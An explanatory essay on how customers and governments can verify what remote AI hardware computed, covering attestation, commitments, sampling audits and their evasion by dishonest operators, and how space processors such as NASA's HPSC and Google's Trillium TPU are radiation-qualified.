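# Verifying the Computation of AI Hardware That Cannot Be Physically Inspected

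## What can be verified about a computer out of reach

Verifying a remote computation means finding out what a computer is and what it did without physical access to it. Computer security researchers have studied this problem for decades. AI has made it more pressing because AI hardware is expensive and most people who depend on it use somebody else's.

The most common customer rents a language model from a provider, sending text in and getting text back. The work runs on hardware that belongs to another party, and the customer receives only the result (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). Another customer buys computing time on a satellite. The startup Starcloud put an Nvidia chip into orbit in late 2025. It will launch a larger system in 2027, according to *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026), and the cloud company Crusoe (2025)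 plans to rent out capacity on a Starcloud satellite. A government may also want to know what a rival's data centre is doing, perhaps because the two have agreed on limits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far China and the United States could cooperate on such checks.

A verifier could ask the operator what the computer is running, but *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The EU, the US and China already have rules under which AI developers report on themselves.

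The prover is the party that operates the hardware and makes a claim about what it computed. The verifier is the party that checks the claim without free access to the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from a 1985 cryptography paper and applies them to governments and companies. The term "prover" is slightly misleading, because it also covers a party that lies about what the hardware computed.

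### The machine and the promise

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

That memory holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Training is the long process of adjusting the weights until the model does well on example data, and inference is running the trained model to produce output. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software selects one, usually with some randomness.

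Suppose a provider sells access to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, and promises to run it at 16-bit precision. Each weight then takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights fill about 140 gigabytes and need two accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Rounding every weight to 8 bits ("quantising" the model) halves the space, so the weights fit on one accelerator. The provider therefore has a motive to run the 8-bit copy while charging for the 16-bit one.

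A customer would probably not notice if a provider replaced a model with its 8-bit copy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, a classifier of the same design had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

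### Five questions

Nearly every way of checking such a promise uses some cryptography. A hash is a short value that anyone can compute from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. The owner of a private key can use it to add a digital signature to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the message has not changed since. A commitment is a value, often a hash, that binds a party to data it can reveal later. If the provider publishes the hash of its 140 gigabytes of weights and later shows an auditor different weights, the hashes will not match.

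A verifier may want to know whether the hardware is genuine, which program the operator loaded, whether the result was correct, whether the machine ran anything else, and where the machine is. A verifier can easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to all of them.

Accelerators can already supply some evidence that they are genuine. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes signed reports that show a third party that a device is, for example, a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. These reports alone do little for the customer of the 70B model, because a genuine, fully updated chip can run either the 8-bit or the 16-bit copy. Aarne writes that verifying the code requires the chip to also have an isolated area whose contents it can report on. He treats the building's physical security separately and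 proposes tamper-evident cameras for it.

If the signed report includes hashes of the software and weights that match the 16-bit model, this rules out the simple swap on that chip. It does not establish that the customer's request went to that chip, and the provider may own thousands. A commitment also binds particular weights, "not a marketing name" (Lim and Yong, 2026, *Seal, Then Sample*), so somebody has to establish which hash belongs to Llama 3.1 70B. Anyone can do this for an open model by downloading the weights and hashing them. For a secret model, the verifier has to take the developer's word or find an auditor to whom the developer will give access.

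A result is correct here if the named model, at the named precision, would give that output for that input, even if the output is factually false. A verifier with its own copy of the weights can test this without knowing anything about the provider's hardware, although randomness in the model's output and small rounding differences between chips make the comparison harder. The test covers only the answers the verifier checks. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which cannot be detected from a single response.

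Machines that return only correct answers could still copy the customer's prompts to a third party, or use quiet hours to train a model that an agreement forbids. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the goal of confirming that declared work ran as the prover declared it from the goal of confirming that nothing undeclared ran. The second goal also covers data centres that the prover never mentioned, where there is no known machine to examine. The two goals require different instruments. A power meter gives some limit on extra work, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that it cannot by itself confirm that the declared work took place.

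A computer's location is almost independent of the other properties to be verified. A model gives the same output in Virginia as in Singapore, and a signed report can be sent equally well from either. Location may still matter to the customer if her data must stay in one country, or to a government that restricts where chips can go. The satellite's position is easy to verify because observers on the ground can track its orbit, but this doesn't show whether an answer came from the satellite or from a server on Earth.

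### Faults and deception

A wrong result can be accidental or deliberate. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, cite studies of large fleets of computers in which about one processor core in a thousand was faulty and returned incorrect arithmetic without raising an error. A provider that bills for 16-bit precision and runs at 8-bit is deceiving its customer. Cai and colleagues mention an intermediate case, in which providers reroute requests to another version of a model when demand is high and do not tell anyone, perhaps with no wish to cheat.

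Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes "Murphy's computer", on which programs must cope with random errors, from "Satan's computer", on which they must cope with malice. He takes the second phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham.

A dishonest prover can respond to a verifier's test, whereas a fault occurs at the same rate whether or not anyone is testing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes how Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only while it lasted. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. A provider can similarly recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

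Alpay and Başaran show that checking a matrix multiplication can take far fewer steps than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose an operator reports that A times B equals C, where each table has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about n³ steps. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, x, and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes about n² steps. If C is wrong, the two results match with a probability of at most one half, and checking k independent columns reduces the chance of missing the error to at most 1 in 2ᵏ. On real hardware, rounding can make the results differ even when C is correct, so the verifier has to allow for small discrepancies. In one test with an alarm threshold of 0.0006, a correct product left a discrepancy of about 0.0003, and a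 single flipped bit raised it to 0.002.

Suppose the operator knows x beforehand, and x is a column of ones. The operator can add 5 to one entry in a row of C and subtract 5 from its neighbour. Cx does not change, so the check passes. By exploiting a known x, Alpay and Başaran got the check to accept a product that was wrong by half its overall size, and a coordinated version of the attack got past a panel of four devices whose outputs agreed bit for bit. A known x is still a good test for accidental errors, which rarely cancel, but it is close to worthless against a cheat. Their remedy is to derive x from a hash of the claimed output, so that the operator has to settle on an answer before x exists.

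So the same record can be strong evidence about faults but almost no evidence about deception. An engineer who exposes a few chips of one type to radiation and counts the errors can predict the error rate of other chips of that type in the same conditions. Engineers rely on this in qualification, the testing that shows a type of part will work in space or another harsh environment, and a supplier's past results are useful there. Against a dishonest prover, the verifier needs evidence that the prover could not have produced if the claim were false, such as the answer to a question the prover could not predict or a signature from a key the prover cannot access.

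Protection against deception does not guarantee protection against faults. If a stray particle flips a bit in the weights after the chip records their hash, the signed report will still match the promised model, but the answer may be wrong.

### The main methods

Fault testing exposes sample chips to the conditions they will face in use and counts the errors. It gives an error rate for a type of hardware but does not show what a particular operator will run on it.

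Redundancy means running the same computation more than once, or on more than one device, and comparing the results. It detects faults that affect only one run, but it detects cheating only if an honest party controls at least one run.

In attestation, a device signs a report of its identity and software with a key stored in its hardware. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the operator has not extracted the key or broken the isolation around the program.

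Replay means running a recorded computation again on trusted hardware and comparing the results. To do this, the verifier, or a machine that both sides trust, needs the inputs and weights, which a company or state may be unwilling to hand over.

A mathematical proof is a short certificate, sent with the result, that anyone can check quickly and a cheat cannot feasibly forge. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps chosen data, such as the weights, secret. Producing one is slow. Xia and colleagues put the time at close to 15 minutes for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

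In an audit by sampling, the prover commits to all of the work, and the verifier then checks a random part of it by replay or proof. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a design in which the verifier of a data centre receives only hashes of the traffic and can challenge any stored record without challenging them all.

The chance that a sample catches false work depends on how much of the work is false. Lim and Yong divided one run of a 70-billion-weight model into 163 pieces. Their audit always checks the first and last pieces, plus a sample of 3 from the other 161. If exactly one of the 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3 in 161, or just under 2%. With eight false pieces and a sample of 20, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 66%. A verifier can also repeat the audit. If one piece is false, 37 independent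 audits of 3 pieces each give about a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 give 95%.

These odds hold only if the prover cannot foresee the draw. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers a fixed rule for choosing which layers of a model (its successive stages of calculation) to check. A prover who knows the rule can put the deviation in a layer that is never checked, so repeating the audit will not find it. Deriving the draw from a hash of the prover's own commitment, much as Alpay and Başaran derive their x, prevents this but leaves a smaller weakness. Lim and Yong describe a prover who falsifies a piece, computes which pieces the hash selects, and starts again with slightly different records if the false piece is among them. On the small model GPT-2, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, so even if each draw had a nine in ten chance of catching the false piece, the prover would need only about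 an eighth of a second on average to get a draw that missed it. Lim and Yong conclude that the random number must come from outside the prover, after the prover has committed, and that the prover must be limited to one commitment per request.

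## How processors for spacecraft are qualified

A space agency loses physical access to a spacecraft's computer at launch, so it does most of its checking beforehand, through qualification. Engineers test sample chips, often to destruction, and follow well-developed rules for deciding how far the results from one chip apply to another.

### A new processor and an old one

NASA's next spaceflight processor, the High Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) processor, is partway through qualification. NASA wants it to meet the needs of the agency's missions "through 2040 and beyond", according to the project page, *High Performance Spaceflight Computing*. In August 2022, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) chose the chip maker Microchip Technology to develop it. The design passed its critical review in 2024 and went to the factory in mid-2025, according to *NASA's HPSC chip transforms how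 spacecraft navigate, land, and explore* in The Brighter Side of News.

JPL began testing a NASA processor in February 2026. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) describes radiation, thermal and shock tests, and functional tests in which the chip processes sensor data from realistic planetary landings. NASA had asked for 100 times the computing capacity of current flight computers, and early results pointed to 500 times the performance of the radiation-hardened chips now in use. Space Daily's *A NASA processor now being tested at JPL is performing 500 times* (2026) warns that individual programs may gain less, and that NASA has not said exactly which older chip it used for the comparison.

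By late October the processor had done well in radiation tests but was not yet qualified for spaceflight. Microchip announced the results on 27 October, and selected customers had already started writing software for the chip, according to EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* (2026). NASA's project page listed space qualification as a step after the testing and gave no completion date. As of August, NASA had not named the processor's first mission.

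The RAD750 is a useful comparison because it has already flown many times. It is a licensed, radiation-hardened version of IBM's PowerPC 750, a commercial processor from the 1990s. BAE Systems' *RAD750 Radiation-hardened PowerPC microprocessor* (2025) dates its first launches to 2005, on missions including Deep Impact and Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. The chip runs at up to 200 megahertz, far slower than an ordinary phone's processor.

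### Defining the environment

Engineers need to know where a chip will fly before they can judge whether it is good enough. A spacecraft near Earth is exposed to protons and electrons trapped by the planet's magnetic field, bursts of particles from the Sun, and cosmic rays from beyond the solar system. The mix changes with altitude, the tilt of the orbit and the Sun's eleven-year cycle. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes common standards for Europe's space agencies and industry, specifies which models to use in ECSS-E-ST-10-04C, its standard on the space environment. Engineers enter the orbit, launch date, mission length and shielding thickness, and the models calculate the total radiation dose the chip will absorb and the number of particles of each type and energy that will reach it.

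Microchip sells the HPSC in two versions because radiation levels differ so much between orbits. The product table in its *PIC64-HPSC Series* lists a "radiation tolerant" chip for low Earth orbit and a "radiation hardened" one for higher orbits and deep space. A mission that moves from a low orbit to a high one may therefore need a different chip, even if its software stays the same.

### Testing for total dose

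Total ionising dose is the radiation a chip absorbs over its life. The radiation traps positive charge in the chip's insulating layers, and as the charge builds up, transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure dose in rad or krad (1,000 rad), and write rad(Si) for energy absorbed in silicon.

The usual test is Method 1019 of MIL-STD-883, the US military's collection of test methods for microcircuits. The method appears in *MIL-STD-883-1* (2024), the current edition. It exposes the chip to gamma rays from cobalt-60. These rays pass through the chip's packaging and do much the same ionising damage as the particles in space.

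Under the 2017 standard *MIL-STD-883K*, the tester normally picks samples at random from the parent population and gives each an identifier so that its measurements before and after irradiation can be compared. The samples must already have passed their ordinary electrical tests. The tester then powers them in the state that will cause the most damage, or the worst state expected in the intended use, and places them near the radiation source. A box of lead and aluminium around the samples keeps out low-energy scattered rays that would distort the dose. Under the standard condition, the chips absorb between 50 and 300 rad per second. Electrical measurements must start within an hour of the end of the exposure because chips keep changing afterwards. The tester also measures at least one control sample to check that the measuring equipment has not drifted.

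At 300 rad per second, a chip absorbs 100 krad in less than six minutes, a dose that takes years to build up in orbit. The test is therefore useful only if fast and slow doses do similar damage, and engineers have found several cases where they do not. *Test Method 1019 (Total Ionizing Dose)* (Turflinger, Kruckmeyer and van Vonno, 2019) describes how each discovery added a step to the method.

In the 1980s, some chips kept degrading after they were removed from the radiation source. To catch this, a tester now exposes the chip to its rated radiation dose, then to another 50% of that dose, bakes it at 100°C for a week with the power on, and measures it again. Texas Instruments runs this test on every new technology, and Turflinger and colleagues report that none has failed.

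In the 1990s, researchers found that some chips with bipolar transistors, an older type still common in power supplies and amplifiers, degrade more when they receive the same radiation dose slowly. A fast test could therefore pass a part that would fail in orbit. Testers now irradiate such parts at about 0.01 rad per second, so a dose of 100 krad takes about 116 days.

The fast test can also be too harsh. Many chips built with CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all modern processors, partly recover if the dose comes slowly. If such a chip drifts outside its limits in the fast test but still works, the tester may leave it powered at room temperature to see whether it recovers. This wait can last at most the specified dose divided by the highest dose rate in the intended use. For 100 krad at 0.1 rad per second, that is a million seconds, or about twelve days. Turflinger and colleagues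 call this "basically a salvage procedure". They proposed making the slow test the main one, arguing that the fast test is only an accelerated version of it.

The European equivalent, a specification from the European Space Components Coordination (ESCC), also accounts for further degradation after the exposure ends. It covers damage to the silicon's crystal structure as well as ionising dose, and lists Method 1019 among its reference documents. Turflinger and colleagues describe the European method as often the simpler of the two.

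NASA's new processor, the hardened HPSC, is rated for a lower radiation dose than the older RAD750. The HPSC is rated for 100 krad, and Microchip reports testing it to 200 krad. The two versions of the RAD750 are rated for 200 krad and 1,000 krad.

### Testing for single-event effects

A single particle can also disturb a chip immediately. It may flip a stored bit, crash the processor, or start a latch-up, in which an unintended path through the silicon conducts a large current until the power is cut and can burn out the chip. Engineers test for these effects at a particle accelerator, because each gamma ray from cobalt-60 deposits too little charge in one place to cause them.

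Engineers use heavy ions to imitate cosmic rays. An ion's power to disturb a chip depends on its linear energy transfer (LET), the energy it deposits per unit of path length, which is usually divided by the material's density and given in MeV·cm²/mg. By changing the type of ion or the angle of the beam, engineers find the LET at which errors begin and how quickly errors increase as LET rises. Many beams cannot get through a chip's packaging, so technicians often have to open the package or thin the silicon first. Protons pass through packaging easily. They cause most of their errors indirectly, when a proton hits a silicon nucleus and the resulting fragments disturb the chip.

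The chip runs a test program in the beam while a separate computer records its errors. The main result is the cross-section, written σ:

σ = N / Φ

N is the number of errors, and Φ is the fluence, the number of particles that passed through each square centimetre. The cross-section has units of area and can be pictured as the size of a target on the chip that produces one error whenever a particle hits it.

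The expected error rate in orbit is then roughly

R = σ × φ

where φ is the flux, the number of particles per square centimetre per day. The cross-section varies with a particle's energy or LET, so the full calculation multiplies the two at each energy and adds up the results:

R = ∫ σ(E) φ(E) dE

For heavy ions, engineers replace energy with LET and also account for the angles at which ions arrive.

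A chip that makes 50 errors while 10¹⁰ protons pass through each square centimetre has a cross-section of 5 × 10⁻⁹ cm². If a million such protons per square centimetre reach the chip each day in orbit, it will make about 0.005 errors a day, or one every 200 days.

Now suppose that the same test produces no errors. The formula gives a cross-section of zero, but a short test of a fairly sensitive chip could also end without an error. Errors from independent particles follow a Poisson distribution, so the probability of seeing none is e^(−σΦ). To find the 95% upper bound, engineers look for the cross-section that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

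e^(−σΦ) = 0.05, so σΦ = ln 20 ≈ 3, and σ ≈ 3 / Φ

With 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre, the upper bound is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². In the same orbit the chip would make at most about 0.0003 errors a day, or one every nine years.

A bound of one error in nine years is low enough for a single flight computer, but a data-centre satellite with a thousand of these chips could still have an error every three or four days. To lower the bound for the whole satellite to one error a year, the engineers would have to see no errors in about 110 times the fluence. At a proton energy of 200 MeV, that fluence would give a chip a dose of about 60 krad, more than the 50 krad rating of the radiation-tolerant HPSC. The engineers would therefore have to share the beam time among several chips and assume that the chips are alike.

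Microchip says the HPSC's system controller had no uncorrected errors and needed no external reset in the single-event tests completed so far. The upper bound this result puts on the error rate depends on the fluence, the number of particles per unit area. EconoTimes does not give the fluence, so readers cannot calculate the bound. The latch-up result is more specific, with the chip passing at 78.2 MeV·cm²/mg under stated operating conditions. ECSS-Q-ST-60-15C, the European standard on protecting electronics from radiation, treats the risk as negligible if errors begin only above 60 MeV·cm²/mg, because so few natural ions deposit more.

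BAE Systems rates the RAD750 at fewer than 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per bit per day in a harsh geostationary environment. At that rate, a million bits would have fewer than one flip in 17 years. But the 70-billion-weight model from the previous section fills 140 gigabytes, or 1.1 trillion bits, so memory with the same error rate would have up to about 180 flips a day before any correction.

The ratings also depend on what the maker counts as the product:

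| Product | Total dose rating | Single-event rating |
|---|---|---|
| RAD750 chip, slower version | 200 krad | Under 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per bit per day; immune to latch-up |
| RAD750 chip, faster version | 1,000 krad | Same as above |
| RAD750 circuit board | 50 krad | 3.62 × 10⁻⁴ errors per board per day; immune to latch-up |
| HPSC, radiation hardened | 100 krad | No latch-up up to 78 MeV·cm²/mg |
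| HPSC, radiation tolerant | 50 krad | No latch-up up to 42 MeV·cm²/mg |

BAE Systems' *RAD750 3U CompactPCI datasheet* (2025) gives figures for the board that amount to one error in about seven and a half years. The board carries a gigabyte of memory and other parts besides the processor. Its dose rating is a quarter of the weaker chip's, probably because one of those parts fails at a lower dose. The HPSC will face the same limit. As Space Daily notes, a working flight computer also needs external memory, power regulation and connectors, which a certificate for the processor does not cover.

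### Screening, lots and records

Even a sound design produces some bad chips. According to *MIL-STD-883K*, engineers should expect two groups in their life tests, a "main" population and a "freak" one. Manufacturers try to remove the freak chips before delivery by burn-in, which means running every chip under power, typically at 125°C for 160 hours or more. A chip with a hidden defect is likely to fail during that time. *MIL-STD-883L* lists burn-in as Method 1015, alongside other tests such as temperature cycling and checks for leaks in the package seal.

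Burn-in can also change how a chip responds to radiation. Method 1019 therefore requires the manufacturer to burn in the radiation samples too, unless earlier work has shown that burn-in has no effect on the response or the parties have agreed on a correction.

Manufacturers can burn in every chip they sell, but ESCC treats its radiation test as destructive, so they irradiate only samples, which engineers keep out of the spacecraft. Engineers infer the radiation tolerance of the chips that fly from samples in the same manufacturing lot, a batch of silicon wafers that went through the same factory steps together. Small changes in those steps can alter how much charge the insulating layers trap, so two lots with the same design can have different tolerances.

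Buyers of hardened parts therefore accept or reject an entire lot based on a sample. Turflinger and colleagues give the sample size as 22 chips for a wafer lot, or four chips per wafer when the maker judges each wafer separately. Two per wafer are enough for chips with more than 4,000 transistors, which includes any modern processor.

If one chip in ten in a large lot were bad, the chance that 22 random chips would all pass is 0.9²², or just under 10%. A clean sample of 22 therefore gives about 90% confidence that at least nine in ten of the chips are good. A sample of seven is much weaker evidence, since it would have about a 13% chance of being clean even if a quarter of the lot were bad. Engineers learn more from small samples by measuring how far each chip has drifted instead of only recording a pass or a fail. If all seven drift by nearly the same small amount, a bad chip in the rest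 of the lot is much less likely.

NASA (2017) used seven chips from the flight lot in a slow dose test of the LM193, a simple bipolar chip that compares two voltages. The report records the part number, the manufacturer (Texas Instruments), the package and the lot date code, 0624A, which by the usual convention means the 24th week of 2006. Without that code, nobody could later show that the tested and flown chips came from the same batch. The lot was more than ten years old by the time of the report, so a test of newly made LM193s would have been poor evidence about it.

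A part can meet a military specification without evidence that it tolerates radiation, so a buyer cannot infer radiation tolerance from the words "military grade" alone. *MIL-M-38510/245B*, a US specification for one family of microcircuits, requires radiation inspection only for parts that the maker intends to mark as radiation hardness assured. The mark is a letter for the dose level, from M for 3 krad to H for 1,000 krad.

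### The design margin

Models of the radiation environment can be wrong by a large factor, particularly about solar storms, and chips vary in how much radiation they tolerate. Projects therefore require parts to survive more than the predicted dose. ECSS-Q-ST-60-15C defines the radiation design margin as the dose at which a part stops meeting its requirements, divided by the dose it will receive by the end of the mission. NASA projects commonly require a margin of two.

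If the models predict 20 krad over a five-year mission, for example, each part must tolerate 40 krad. The radiation-tolerant HPSC and the RAD750 board, both rated for 50 krad, would qualify. A part rated for 30 krad would not, although it could survive the predicted dose.

A chip that passes a radiation test above its rated dose does not necessarily have spare capacity. Texas Instruments' *UC1843A-SP QML class V, radiation hardened current-mode PWM controller* describes a power-supply chip that is rated for 30 krad and also passes at 45. Method 1019 requires the extra 50% for parts that are sensitive to slow doses, because even the slow test delivers radiation faster than space does. A designer who treats the extra 15 krad as spare capacity is counting the same margin twice. Microchip likewise tested the HPSC to 200 krad and rates it at 100, but it has not explained how the two numbers relate,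 so a buyer should design to the lower one.

### Ordinary commercial parts

Hardened chips are slow and expensive, and none comes close to the speed of a modern AI accelerator. Many spacecraft therefore carry ordinary commercial parts. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the technology company HPE has run commercial computers on the International Space Station. The paper also reports measurements from BUPT-1, a satellite with commercial processors, showing that heat and available energy limited how much computing the satellite could do.

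Space agencies accept commercial parts if the buyer does the evaluation and testing that the manufacturer would do for a hardened part. EEE-INST-002, NASA's 2003 instructions on choosing electronic parts, defines three levels of risk and lists extra screening and qualification tests for commercial chips in plastic packages. The European standard for commercial components, ECSS-Q-ST-60-13C, also requires an evaluation of the part, screening, and tests on each lot. Engineers then design around the remaining weaknesses. They can run a part below its maximum voltage, cut its power automatically when the current jumps, add error-correcting codes to the memory, or run the same computation on several computers and take the majority answer. Google began this process for its own AI chip by testing it in a proton beam.

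Testing still cannot tell the buyer everything that a supplier of hardened parts knows. A commercial manufacturer may move production to another factory, or change the layout of the silicon, and keep the same part number. Customers on the ground would see no difference, but the change could double the chip's sensitivity to radiation. The date code on a commercial package often shows when it was assembled, not which wafers the silicon came from, so one box may contain chips from several lots. If a buyer tests 22 chips from one box and flies chips from another, the 90% confidence no longer applies, because the 22 are not a random sample of the chips that fly. The test still shows that the design can survive, but the buyer is partly guessing whether the chips it flies will. A larger margin can cover that uncertainty only if the lots do not differ too much.

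A supplier that adapts a commercial design itself can keep some of the evidence. Microchip's *Rad Tolerant Rad Hard IC Brochure* describes radiation-tolerant versions of commercial chips that withstand at least 30 krad and come with a radiation report on every functional block. The hardened version of HPSC is to meet QML-Y, a US military quality class for space parts, while the tolerant version follows JESD47, the electronics industry's ordinary stress-test standard. JESD47 has no radiation requirement, so buyers of the tolerant version depend more on Microchip's own radiation data.

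### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Aircraft makers put more weight on the design process. DO-254, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2000, sorts airborne hardware into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The developer writes down each requirement, traces it through the design and shows by analysis and test that the finished hardware meets it. At the highest levels, someone other than the designer has to check the work. This documentation is needed because a complex chip has more possible states than anyone could test, so some of the confidence has to come from the design process. A developer who buys a commercial chip cannot see its design record, so DO-254 lets the developer rely partly on the chip's service history and the manufacturer's quality control. This evidence is weaker, and it is the same kind that space agencies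 accept.

Nuclear regulators care most about an accident late in a plant's life. The US rule, 10 CFR 50.49, requires testers to age sample equipment to its condition at the end of its installed life, then expose it to the heat, pressure, steam and radiation of the accident it must survive, plus a margin. The plant's owner must keep the record open to audit for as long as the equipment is installed. To use an ordinary commercial item, the owner can identify the characteristics that matter for safety and check them by testing the item, surveying the supplier, watching the manufacture or studying past performance. Nuclear and space testing overlap enough that ASTM, a standards organisation, covers space, military and nuclear power electronics in a single guide to radiation dose testing.

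### What qualification takes for granted

In all these fields, the tester has to know the design. Changing the silicon, the package or the supply voltage can make an old result irrelevant, so the records include revision numbers and date codes. The tested samples also have to represent the parts in use, and the tester usually relies on the supplier's honesty for this. In 2019, for example, NASA concluded that Sapa Profiles, a metal supplier whose certificates had looked in order, had falsified test results for aluminium parts over many years. It also concluded that the faulty metal had led to the loss of two science satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011. In both launches, the rocket's nose cone failed to separate.

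A customer who rents computing in orbit has less access to the hardware than NASA had to that metal. The operator could qualify one chip and launch another, or show a genuine test report for a lot it never flew. An inspector could prevent this by drawing the samples at random from the flight lot and watching the rest be installed in the satellite. Few customers will have that access, and it can't be arranged after launch.

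The formulas also assume that the source of errors does not change in response to the test. Protons meet this assumption, and they strike bits regardless of how much those bits matter to the customer, so a few hours in a beam can stand in for years in orbit. Proton testing cannot bound the likelihood that an operator will run the 8-bit copy of a model, because that decision has no cross-section to measure.

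## Google's radiation test of an AI chip, and the satellites that follow

In November 2025 Google published the first radiation test of a high-performance AI accelerator. The chip, Trillium, is a version of the TPU that Google offers to its cloud customers, and it was not hardened against radiation. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team ran the chip in a proton beam and counted the errors.

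The test is part of Project Suncatcher, Google's research into data centres made of satellites. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) describes satellites that would carry TPUs along the line between day and night, where their solar panels would be in sunlight nearly all the time. One possible cluster has 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometres, all within a kilometre of the cluster's centre, exchanging data by laser. The project's economics depend on launch prices, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if SpaceX flies some 180 Starship rockets a year. Launching a satellite would then cost roughly as much, per kilowatt and year, as electricity for a data centre on Earth.

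The plan also depends on ordinary chips surviving in orbit. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, rules out radiation-hardened chips for affordable AI in space, partly because they are several generations behind.

### The chip in the beam

Google used standard modelling tools to calculate a dose of about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission, for the planned orbit with shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. Van Berkel writes that Google "observed" this dose, but no beam test on the ground could have measured it. The dose also depends heavily on the shielding. Ten millimetres of aluminium weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so a satellite designer has a good reason to use less, which would raise both the dose and the error rates.

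Google used the cyclotron at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory of the University of California, Davis, which produced 67 MeV protons. The beam was 8 centimetres wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Its intensity ranged from about 2 rad a minute, which is the dose the chip would receive in five days in orbit, to about 1 krad a minute, which would have delivered the five-year dose in 45 seconds.

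To run the chip at full power, the engineers had to leave its main heatsink on. That heatsink sits on top and would have blocked the protons, so they aimed the beam from below. The beam passed through about a millimetre of aluminium in the server's case, then a second, smaller heatsink and the circuit board, before it reached the silicon. Protons of 67 MeV can travel through about 18 millimetres of aluminium but only 6.5 millimetres of copper. Radiation-sensitive film confirmed that most of the protons got through. They lost energy on the way and arrived with a spread of energies, and their collisions with the metal produced neutrons and gamma rays that also hit the chip.

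The chip ran three kinds of workload. Memory tests wrote patterns to the high-bandwidth memory and read them back. Computing tests kept the arithmetic units busy and used that memory very little. The third workload ran a transformer, the type of model behind today's language models, from start to finish. The memory tests logged each error and continued. The other two workloads stopped at the first significant error so that the engineers could record the dose the chip had absorbed before it failed.

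Google converted these doses into cross-sections. One rad from this beam corresponds to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre. If the chip makes one error per D rad on average, then

σ = 1 / (7.9 × 10⁶ × D) ≈ 1.27 × 10⁻⁷ / D cm²

### Dose damage and single errors

Accumulated dose affected the memory first. Its stress tests began to show irregularities at 2 krad, about 2.7 times the five-year dose. This is above the twofold margin that NASA projects commonly require, but below 3 krad, the lowest level for which the US military marks a part as radiation hardness assured. All the other tests still ran correctly at 15 krad, the highest dose Google tried, though only one chip received that dose. Beals calls Trillium "surprisingly radiation-hard", which seems fair for total dose in this orbit.

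His summary leaves out the rates of single-event errors, which are less reassuring. The last column below shows each rate from the paper multiplied by 150 rad a year.

| Event | Average dose per event | Expected rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in the TPU | 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on workload | 7.5 to 10 a year |
| Uncorrectable error in the TPU's high-bandwidth memory | 44 rad | 3.4 a year |
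| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rad | one in 33 years |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rad | one in 3 years |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rad | one in 2.7 years |

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that the hardware does not report. Google's engineers could detect it because they knew what the right result was, but a customer who sends a new question to a satellite does not know the right answer.

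Google inferred that most of these silent errors came from the processor's logic and the small, fast memory built into the processor, because wrong results appeared without any warning from the high-bandwidth memory's error-correcting codes. These codes detect bits that flip while data is in storage, but they can't detect that the processor calculated a number incorrectly before storing it.

The memory figure is an average over 203 errors, so its statistical uncertainty is about 7%. The TPU crash rate is probably much less certain, because at one crash per 5 krad, even the chip that absorbed 15 krad would have crashed only about three times.

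The host, an ordinary AMD server that the TPU is attached to, crashed far more readily than the TPU did. The combined crash rate for its processor and memory would be about one every 17 months in orbit, so a satellite operator who hardened only the TPU would still have to restart the server regularly, though the crashes would be easy to notice.

### From one chip to ten thousand

Google reports one silent error per 17 rad for a typical transformer. In orbit, that is about 9 errors a year, or one every 41 days of continuous work. If the chip performs one inference a second, roughly one inference in 3 million goes wrong. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this rate "likely acceptable" for inference.

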